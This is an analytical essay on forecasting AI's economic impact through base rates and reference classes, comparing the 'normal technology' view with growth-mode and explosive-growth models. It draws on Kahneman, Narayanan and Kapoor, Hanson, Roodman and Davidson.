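# Base rates, reference classes and the outside view in forecasting AI

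## What base rates, reference classes and the outside view are

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among past cases of a given kind, which are called the reference class. Insurers set premiums from base rates, and doctors use them when they tell patients the survival rate for a disease. People who forecast artificial intelligence want to do something similar, but they disagree about which past cases resemble AI. Some compare it with earlier technologies such as electricity, some compare it with much rarer upheavals such as the invention of farming, and some think no comparison is good enough to forecast from. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained forecasting from base rates with the story of a committee he ran in Israel in the 1970s.

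*Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, describes a committee he was on that was writing a high school curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, the committee had an outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons, and everyone thought the work was going well. Kahneman asked each member to write down privately how long the team would need to get a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how long other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that he could not think of any that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared,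 Fox said it was slightly below average.

Fox had written down about two years a few minutes earlier. He knew enough to see that this was far too short, but had not thought to use what he knew. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later. By then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the textbook.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting. An inside view is a forecast made from the details and causes of the case itself, here the chapters still to write and the pace so far, with a few months added for safety. An outside view is a forecast made from the statistics of a reference class, here the teams that Fox remembered. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, applied the distinction to business decisions and argued that decision makers treat each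 problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. Under their strict definition, which Kokotajlo (2021) quotes in *Taboo “Outside View”*, the outside view "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand" and relies on "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects".

Kahneman argues that the outside view is useful even though it ignores the details of a plan, because those details leave out most of what will delay it. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies held up his textbook. Nobody includes such events in a schedule because each is unlikely, but something similar happens on almost every long project. The completion times of past teams include these delays, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them.

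Kahneman calls the figure from the class alone a baseline prediction. The forecaster then adjusts it for the details of the case. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York, your best guess at her height is the average for women in the city. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, you guess higher. Similarly, Fox's remark that the team was slightly below average was a reason to forecast a slightly worse outcome than the already grim baseline.

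Lovallo and Kahneman turned this into a five-step procedure in 2003, and *The outside view*, a chapter of an online textbook, reprints it. The forecaster picks a reference class, works out the spread of outcomes in it, and guesses where the present case falls in that spread. He then estimates how reliable such guesses are and moves his guess towards the class average, moving it further the less reliable they are. If *m* is the class average, *g* is the guess, and *r* is the correlation between guesses and outcomes, which here runs from 0 to 1, the corrected forecast is *m* + *r*(*g* − *m*). The forecast therefore ranges from the class average when such guesses are worthless (*r* = 0) to the original guess when they are perfect (*r* = 1).

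Lovallo and Kahneman give the example of a film that someone expects to earn $95 million, in a class of films that averaged $40 million, with a correlation of 0.6 between forecasts and outcomes. The formula gives 40 + 0.6 × 55, or $73 million. They print $62 million, which looks like a slip because it moves the guess 60% of the way to the average, when a correlation of 0.6 calls for 40%. Under their calculation, a perfect forecaster would have to replace his guess with the average, which contradicts their own rule that less reliable guesses need more correction.

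The committee story illustrates the method but is very weak evidence for it. Fox worked from memory, and Kahneman concedes that the accuracy of the forecast in this one case "was surely a fluke". The story has also been retold many times. The 1993 version, reprinted in Yudkowsky's *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* (2007), gives Fox's figure as 40% and a few lines later calls it "an even chance of failure". In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking* (2007), Kahneman admits that he no longer knows whether he remembers the event or the story. He defends the general claim that the outside view will give a roughly correct forecast if the reference class is properly chosen, which experiments and forecasting tournaments can test. Choosing the class is the hard part, because any case belongs to many classes that give it different probabilities. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

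### Why AI strains the method

Fox could answer Kahneman because many teams had attempted the same thing and he knew how their attempts had ended. Forecasters of AI have no such record for the events they care about most. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has not arrived, and people have not permanently lost control of AI systems. Forecasters therefore have to use similar events, and the closest ones are few. Steam power, nuclear weapons, farming and the appearance of the human species each resemble advanced AI in some respects, but they have so little in common with one another that an average over them would not mean much.

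Lovallo and Kahneman advise choosing a reference class "broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable". A film studio can usually meet both requirements, but for AI they conflict. The class of all new technologies is very large, but most of them never had effects on the scale that people hope for or fear from AI. The class of changes that remade the whole economy is a closer match, but by the usual count it has only two members, farming and industry.

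Choosing a reference class can also require inside-view knowledge. In one of Lovallo and Kahneman's examples, a chemical company plans a plant to make olefins, a raw material for plastics, with a new processing technology. The natural reference class is existing olefin plants, but chemical plants of any kind that used a new process may be a better one, because the newness of the technology may affect the outcome more than the product does. To judge this, the company needs some idea of what causes plants to go wrong, which is inside-view knowledge. Muehlhauser (2013) makes the general point in *Model Combination and Adjustment* that an outside view works best when the cases in the class share a causal structure with the thing being forecast. Someone who classes AI with other technologies is assuming, perhaps correctly but without any frequency to support it, that its being a technology matters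 more than its being intelligent.

Kokotajlo opens his essay with an acquaintance's argument that because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, any attempt to understand one must use outside-view considerations. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can; a takeoff is a fast rise in its abilities from there.) Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would be far more useful if there had been many takeoffs to learn from. On the narrow definition of the outside view, he is plainly right. The acquaintance might answer that nobody has a tested causal model of a takeoff either, but that is a reason to be unsure, and there would still be no past takeoffs to learn from.

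### How the term spread

Planners of large projects kept the strict meaning of "outside view". In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg describes it as resting on "actual performance in a reference class of comparable projects". His database of such projects gave planners a reference class, which they used for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail railway.

The term reached people who think about future technology by another route. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a message to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. He later wrote about the distinction on the blog Overcoming Bias, and it spread from there to LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. *Superforecasting*,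 a 2015 book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner about people with top records in forecasting tournaments, brought the term to a wider audience. In a passage quoted on Econlib, Tetlock and Gardner advise a reader guessing whether a particular family owns a pet to start with the share of American households that own one, about 62%, and only then consider the family.

Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI, studied *Superforecasting* and the research behind it around 2019, and urged people to use the outside view far more. By June 2021 he wanted them to stop using the term. He had listed the things people did when they said they were using the outside view, drawing on what he calls "fuzzy memory" of hundreds of conversations. The right-hand column below explains the items on his list.

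| Practice | What the forecaster does | What the forecast rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Counts how often similar events happened in similar situations | Past frequencies |
| Trend extrapolation | Extends the growth of world output to date the arrival of AGI | One series of data, and the assumption that it continues |
| Mixing of methods | Gets several answers in several ways and averages them | The methods, and weights chosen by intuition |
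| Bias correction | Moves a date back because enthusiasts surround him | A guess at the size of one bias |
| Deference to the many | Adopts the view of an expert survey, a market or conventional wisdom | Other people's judgement, whatever lies behind it |
| Distrust of the weird | Marks a claim down because it sounds like science fiction | A feeling of strangeness |
| Priors | Starts from a low probability because the event seems rare | Sometimes a reference class, sometimes bare intuition |

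An eighth entry was a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which forecasts transformative AI from estimates of the computing power it would need. Kokotajlo put it on both this list and a matching list of things people call the inside view. It looks like an inside view compared with a simple extrapolation of economic growth, but like an outside view compared with trusting one well-placed executive.

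The classification of trend extrapolation has changed the most. Hanson's 2005 message quotes a 2002 review in which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers place it under the inside view. By 2021 Kokotajlo was hearing people call it the outside view, although he also heard "inside view" used when someone gave an argument for choosing a particular trend. *Inside vs. outside view*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, records two further uses of "outside view". One is the opinion you hold after allowing for the fact that other people disagree with you. The other is the third-person perspective, as when someone explains a depressed patient's behaviour by brain chemistry rather than by the patient's own reasons.

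Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. Nobody counted, and the figure describes one circle of people who argue about AI, so it is weak evidence. His main criticism does not depend on it. Reference class forecasting earned its good reputation on particular kinds of problem, and he thinks people treat everything else in the table as if it had earned the same reputation. Bias correction is his clearest example. The original lesson was that a reference class can correct a bias. Someone who says his friends are too excited about AI, and adds ten years to his forecast "on the outside view", has picked the ten years by intuition and considered only one of the biases that might affect him, though he may still be right to add them. Kokotajlo says that every tool on both lists has its uses, including distrust of the weird, and asks only that people name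 the tool they are using.

### Patterns and mechanisms

Muehlhauser had proposed a milder fix in 2013, which was to always say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" as a reminder that there are others. Kokotajlo considered returning to the term's original meaning but decided it was too late. Two readers who later reviewed his essay on LessWrong thought he had gone too far.

One of them argued that misuse is a poor reason to give up a word, since people misuse "truth" and "entropy" as well. On the forum, "tabooing" a word was meant to be an exercise in which you do without it for a while to recall why you wanted it. This reviewer thought the slogan had mostly made conversations worse, and that asking people what they meant would have been enough. Kokotajlo called that sensible but stood by his stronger version. His position depended partly on how the slogan works in practice, and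 some people had reported that it helped their conversations, while this reviewer reported the opposite. He thought that, ideally, a poll of the community would show whether people had applied the taboo too zealously.

The other reviewer liked the essay but kept using both terms. On this reviewer's account, the practices on the outside list use patterns as evidence, while those on the inside list involve reasoning about mechanisms and causes. That difference is real, and it helps a listener follow what someone is trying to do with an argument. It fits most of the table, though deference is hard to place because the people you defer to may have reasoned either way. The reviewer also dropped the implication Kokotajlo was attacking, that an "outside" argument is better or scientifically supported. The two therefore seem to me closer than they sound.

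In practice, people still sometimes use the term "outside view" for deference to other people's opinions. Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, puts a 50% chance on AGI by 2034 and 75% by 2045, where AGI means AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He reserves part of the remaining 25% for what he calls the Outside View argument, that some smart people think such late dates are possible. He also leans towards one colleague's later dates over another's earlier ones, partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons". Neither use involves a count of past cases. In the same essay, he estimates how long such an AI would take to spread through the economy. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years, and shortens that to a median of about ten because AI has spread faster so far. This is much closer to what Kahneman meant, although it relies on a single precedent and Alexander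 does not call it an outside view.

From here on, "outside view" means only a forecast made from the statistics of a reference class, not from the details of the case. The term doesn't cover trend extrapolation, deference, or analogies, which are comparisons with one or a few past cases, like Alexander's with the personal computer. A prior is the probability someone holds before looking at the evidence specific to a case, and it counts as an outside view only when it comes from a reference class.

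## The view that AI is one more general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, spreads through most of the economy and keeps improving for decades. If AI is one, forecasters can draw on past cases, which suggest that AI will change the economy enormously but slowly.

The best-known argument for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expect AI to have profound effects, though many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. They oppose the view that AI is something like a separate species, which might become superintelligent and escape human control. The most widely read version of that view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo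 and colleagues published the same month, in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people.

### Why diffusion would set the pace

People often use "AI progress" to mean several things that happen at different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" for developing new methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for developing products that use those methods. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion comes last. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, describes it as the changes to work processes, organisations, laws and norms that support adoption. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software. The language model is the invention, a code editor built on it is the innovation, and individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Full adaptation might mean software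 tailored to each person.

A better model speeds up only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the essay argues that this tells us very little about whether it can practise law, because the exam rewards memorisation and leaves out most of what lawyers do. Someone still has to build a reliable legal product, and law firms have to reorganise their work around it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) traces this part of the argument to the general-purpose technologies of the last two centuries, which spread only as fast as people and institutions could change.

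Some of these changes are much harder than learning to use a new tool. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the downsides of not modernising it are obvious. Replacing it requires many organisations to act together, and they don't do so just because better technology exists.

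The essay therefore predicts slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing quickly. Interest in it surged in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor told their new supporters that they might have misunderstood the argument.

### Steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, at around 0.4 percentage points a year. Early engines burned so much coal that many mills kept their water wheels, and the larger gains came only with high-pressure engines and the railways.

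Writers on AI cite electricity more than any other case. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, describes what happened when American factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors. Most owners put one large motor where the engine had stood. They kept the overhead shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, and the cramped multi-storey buildings that fitted the shafts, so productivity barely improved. The gains arrived in the 1920s, about forty years after electricity entered the factories. By then, owners had given each machine its own motor and moved into single-storey plants laid out around the flow of materials. Onedio's *Yeni Motor, Eski Fabrika*, a Turkish article that retells this story, adds that port operators who handled shipping containers with old cranes on old quays gained far less than they had hoped.

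Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation now known as the Solow paradox. American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, but Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls the boom a disappointment because it faded after about ten years. He also thinks people rely too heavily on electrification as a precedent. The great productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies, so a forecaster cannot infer growth from the arrival of an invention alone.

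These cases are much stronger evidence that the main gains from AI will come slowly than that they will take any particular number of years. The main gains came about 80 years after Watt's patent, 40 years after electricity reached factories, and 25 years after the first microprocessor in 1971. Someone who averages these delays and counts from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would expect the main gains from AI around 2070. Someone who thinks the delays are getting shorter would expect them before 2047. The starting dates are also debatable, since businesses were using computers in the 1950s. People also tend to call something a general-purpose technology only after it has spread, so the reference class leaves out any technology that looked just as promising and then failed.

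Three cases are too few for a base rate, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to have one. They make little use of probabilities, and say that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how technology affects society. They use the history to set a default, assuming that AI is similar enough to past technologies for the usual patterns of diffusion to apply unless specific evidence shows otherwise. In the terms used here, their argument is an inside view supported by analogies, although people often describe it as the outside view on AI.

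### What follows for AI

If AI follows this pattern, its full economic effects will take decades to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do many jobs better than the best AI systems for at least the next 50 years. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work after the industrial revolution, and that a growing share of human work would then consist of controlling AI.

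On this view, AI would raise growth by an amount within the range that earlier technologies produced. *The pause before the gale*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast that investment in AI will add a little over 0.4 percentage points to real economic growth in 2026–27, including productivity benefits. Crafts estimates that steam added about as much at its peak. The two figures measure different things, though, because much of Morgan Stanley's comes from the investment itself.

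The view also implies that ordinary institutions can deal with most of the harm. Doctors who use AI, for example, are already subject to malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation. Deliberate misuse needs a separate argument, because an attacker can use a new capability at once and has no organisation to reform first. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this and rely instead on resilience, which means strengthening defences across society. They oppose trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading the way governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear restrictions work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they expect hostile states to match the leading models within months.

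The economic argument has persuaded more people than the safety argument. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts that AI's effects on jobs have so far looked normal, but he thinks its risks are not normal because AI models develop dangerous abilities that their developers did not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the restrictions he favours would burden everyone who uses AI for good purposes. This objection is fair, but it doesn't show that resilience would be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that no reference class exists from which to estimate the probability of human extinction, the largest risk.

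### How fast AI is spreading

ChatGPT's user growth looks like strong evidence against slow diffusion. It reached 100 million users in about two months, and a widely shared chart shows how much longer Netflix, Spotify and Facebook took to reach similar milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor think the chart is nearly worthless because Spotify was invitation-only, Netflix charged for a subscription, and a social network is of little use until your friends have joined. They add that ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later. Growth then picked up again, and in October 2025 OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users.

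Their better argument is that deployment differs from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but this does not show how much they use it or what for. Narayanan's slides cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes the choice of such measures. Hours are certainly an odd measure for a tool meant to save time, because if an AI system does an hour's work in a minute, the time someone spends using it is a poor indication of how much work it did.

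Another of their figures partly undermines their case. Almost a year after OpenAI released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, gives this figure for free users and puts paying users at under 7%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Few people had been using the best models available to them because they had to select them from a menu, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with one product update.

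Businesses are adopting AI at a moderate pace. Morgan Stanley estimated in late 2025 that only about 10% of firms regularly used it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The two sources probably asked different questions, so the gap between 10% and 18% may mean little. If the Census figure kept rising at the same rate, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031. But such a survey counts a firm where one department uses a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its whole business around AI.

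Profits have been slower to appear. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to operating profit. Onedio's article cites research that found a pattern much like the one in David's factories. About three quarters of the firms with strong results from AI had redesigned their workflows, compared with about a quarter of the rest. This does not prove that the redesign caused the results, because well-run firms may be better both at redesigning workflows and at getting results from AI.

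The revenue of AI companies is harder to reconcile with slow diffusion. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026) in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that the annualised revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Customers rarely pay so much for something they have only tried out of curiosity. But $65 billion is only about 0.2% of American GDP, and some of it comes from other countries. Revenue could therefore grow very fast for several more years before it had a noticeable effect on economic growth.

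So far, the national statistics look ordinary. Thompson cites average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. The clearest sign of disruption is a large employment gap among young workers in a small part of the workforce. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), sees nothing unusual in how people have taken up AI and calls its adoption boring.

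Ordinary statistics in 2026 give very little reason to prefer the normal technology view to that of *AI 2027*, because both predicted them. *AI 2027* also predicts that AI will spread gradually until it can do nearly everything people do.

### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

The main objection is that AI might do the work needed to adopt it. To redesign factories around electric motors, owners had to wait for engineers and managers who understood them. An AI system that could do anything an engineer or manager does could plan the new layout, write the missing software and train the staff itself. The delays in the historical cases came largely from a shortage of people who could do such work, and copies of such a system would end the shortage. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole debate depends on whether AI can learn to do everything a person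 can, including managing other AIs. He has not heard a reason why it could not, and he points out that companies can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and train the next model on the recordings.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the obstacles lie mostly outside the AI system, so improving the system will not remove them. A drug trial still takes as long as the patients take to respond, and a regulator may refuse to rely on an AI system's output. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not bottlenecks, because earlier technology had already made them fast. In legal services, they expect competition to cancel much of the gain, as both sides use cheaper work to produce more of it.

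They also think that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, would not lead to superintelligence, because the research needs feedback from the real world. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay arguing that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The essay draws on two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). Agents did all the engineering on questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The two cases show that the agents were not good enough at the time, but not how long that will remain true.

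The reply works well for hospitals, courts and air traffic control, but less well for a new company built around AI from the start, which has no old equipment or procedures to replace. New factories also led the adoption of electricity, but they needed land, buildings and years of construction, and a software company needs much less. The reply also leaves open how much of the delay comes from rules and physical processes and how much from a shortage of skilled work. If the shortage causes most of the delay, very capable AI would shorten it considerably.

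### What would count against the view

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors in the magazine Asterisk. The two sides agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that the normal technology view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. The three on the *AI 2027* side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its development. All five expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025.

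High test scores would not count against the view, because both sides expected them. According to the statement, AI systems might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. The best model scored under 1% on that test when it launched in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests measure the wrong thing, since a model can be excellent at fixing isolated software bugs and still be unable to replace a software engineer.

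According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People could argue for a long time about whether a given product passes this test. The joint statement gives a more precise example. All five authors thought that at the end of 2029 AI might still not be able to reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

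The 2025 essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The prediction may still hold on a strict reading, because giving to charity is not quite acting against your own interests.

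Another test, based on the historical class, is whether productivity soars before firms have had time to reorganise. American productivity growth reached roughly 3% a year in the computer boom. Several years of growth well above that in the early 2030s would have no precedent among steam, electricity and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI starts to improve itself. They think that if it is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole, because the two sides disagree about what causes technology to change society, not just how fast.

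## The view that AI belongs with the growth revolutions or the rise of humans

Some forecasters think AI belongs with farming and industry, which made the world economy grow many times faster. Electricity and computers changed how people worked but did not speed up growth nearly as much. Other forecasters compare AI with the appearance of the human species. Both comparisons allow for much larger and faster effects than the history of electricity suggests.

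### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided the last two million years into growth modes, long periods when the economy doubled at a roughly steady pace. He fitted a sum of exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. In such a sum, a fast-growing part of the economy starts out too small to notice and eventually outgrows everything else. Hanson also added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains since about 550 million years ago, because he thought an economy had to wait for an animal with hands and a large enough brain.

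| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Next doubling time if industry gave way to a mode faster by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 148 times | about 5 weeks |
| Farming | 860 years | 267 times | about 3 weeks |
| Industry | about 15 years | 57 times | about 3 months |

The last column divides the industrial economy's doubling time of 15 years by each of the three speed-ups. If the next transition resembles one of the earlier ones, the world economy will double every three weeks to three months. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year.

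Hanson's own figure is even shorter, at 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The table leaves out a term in his sum with a doubling time of 58 years, which dominated from 1730 to 1903. He could not find a natural interpretation for this term, and thought he needed it only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a simple sum allows. So he combined the modes with a different formula, (*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>, where *x* and *y* are the old and new modes. When *a* is large the economy switches abruptly, and when *a* is close to zero the switch takes a very long time. The new formula made the 58-year term unnecessary. In this version industry's true doubling time is 6.3 years, and the economy had been growing more slowly because it was still in transition. The three speed-ups become roughly 150, 250 and 140, and dividing 6.3 years by them gives his figure.

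This result depends heavily on the choice of formula. If the 58-year term counts as a mode, the last two speed-ups are by factors of only about 15 and 4, and the next doubling time could be as long as four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson's June 1998 message to a mailing list, gave a range of one month to four years. The second formula reduced the total squared error by only 8.5%, which is a weak reason to prefer a forecast of two weeks over one of four years. It also put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020 and implied that the economy would then be doubling about every 12 or 13 years, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

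The method is even less informative about when the next mode would start. Hanson's dates ranged from 1963, which had already passed, to 2162, depending on what he assumed the modes have in common. When he tested his preferred formula on data up to 1900 only, he got almost the same doubling time for industry as with the full data, but the midpoint of the transition moved from 2020 to 2060.

The calculation does not show that AI will cause the next mode, though Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause. In another essay from the same year, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he argued that a single new technology was unlikely to produce very fast growth. To do so, it would have to raise the return on even the worst investment people still make, which would mean improving almost every kind of capital at once. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin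 Hanson* (2019), he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. A forecaster can therefore accept the growth modes and still expect human-level AI to arrive late.

### Growth that speeds up continuously

Hanson assumed that growth jumps from one steady rate to another. In a 2020 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman instead tried a model in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. His data begin in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, and end in 2019.

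Suppose output is *Y* and its growth rate is proportional to *Y*<sup>*B*</sup>, where *B* is greater than zero. Each doubling then takes a fixed proportion less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so output becomes infinite on a definite date. On Roodman's fitted curve, each doubling takes about a third less time than the last, and output becomes infinite in 2047.

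Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, using mathematics that economists developed to price stock options. The model made infinite output almost certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either side, though he had hoped the shocks would make it merely possible. Roodman does not believe that output can be infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the model breaks down beyond some point and that the economy's long-run path is unstable. When he added natural resources to a related model, the boom used them up and output collapsed.

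A famous earlier forecast failed in the same way. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman also tested his model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing its forecast with what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths. The next two data points were also surprisingly high, and all four since 1990 were surprisingly low. The model therefore does worst on the industrial revolution and on recent decades, the periods that matter most for a forecast about AI.

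Roodman's colleague Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. At that rate, output would double every 2.6 years, which is very fast by past standards but much slower than Hanson's next mode. Davidson started from two records that suggest opposite answers. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. But the growth rate of world output passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Extrapolating this second record would put 30% growth within a few decades, and Roodman's model gives a median date of 2043.

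Davidson looked for a theory that could explain both records, rather than choosing between them by extrapolation, and concluded that explosive growth this century is "plausible but far from certain". He thought stagnation was plausible too. The economists in the largest survey he could find were far more confident. All of them gave at least a 90% chance that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only for the 20th century and did not ask them about advanced AI.

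Of the three, only Hanson takes an outside view in the strict sense, because he forecasts from a reference class of three transitions. Roodman extrapolates a trend, and Davidson argues mostly from an inside view of what causes growth.

### Few cases, poor data and a slowdown

Only two of Hanson's three transitions count, because the first compares the size of animal brains with the size of the human economy. Two cases cannot establish that there will be another growth mode, or how much faster it would be. They also cannot establish that growth will stay at its current rate. Davidson makes this last point in defence of explosive growth, arguing that a little over a century of steady growth is a short time in a record where the growth rate has risen a hundredfold. I think he is right, but his argument only widens the range of possible futures and does not make Hanson's figure of two weeks any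 more likely.

The quality of the data is a more serious problem, which is central to Ben Garfinkel's critique, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so De Long derived his ancient figures from population estimates by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income. The population estimates are also partly guesswork. Most researchers use those of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who acknowledged that they had occasionally "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

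The data are so loose that very different histories fit them. According to Davidson, Garfinkel proposes that growth rose in one slow step around the industrial revolution, and doubts that new ideas were the main source of growth before then. On that account, growth has no general tendency to accelerate. Davidson thinks this history probably needs another step around 10,000 BCE, for farming, and he points out that someone who accepts past steps still has to explain why there won't be another. Roodman replied to Garfinkel that neither he nor Hanson had specified a full statistical model, so nobody could say how well their accounts fitted the data. The complaint is reasonable, but a better test would still have to rely on the same ancient data.

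Some of the evidence depends less on the exact figures. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky treats it as undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since the industrial revolution than at any time before. Rough estimates are enough to show that. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as one would expect if larger populations produce more ideas. But five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia may have come out ahead of Australia because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

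The third difficulty is that growth stopped accelerating. In Davidson's explanation, for most of history more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. This loop could accelerate growth because many people can use the same idea at once. An economy that doubles its workers and factories can double its output. If new ideas also make every factory twice as productive, its output quadruples. After about 1880, families in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. This broke the loop, because extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous.

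AI could restore the feedback between economic growth and new ideas. If AI systems could replace people in production and research, a growing economy could build more of them, and they would produce more ideas. This means the recent slowdown need not last, provided that AI can do nearly all the work. When Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will diffuse slowly, they are largely denying that this condition will be met soon.

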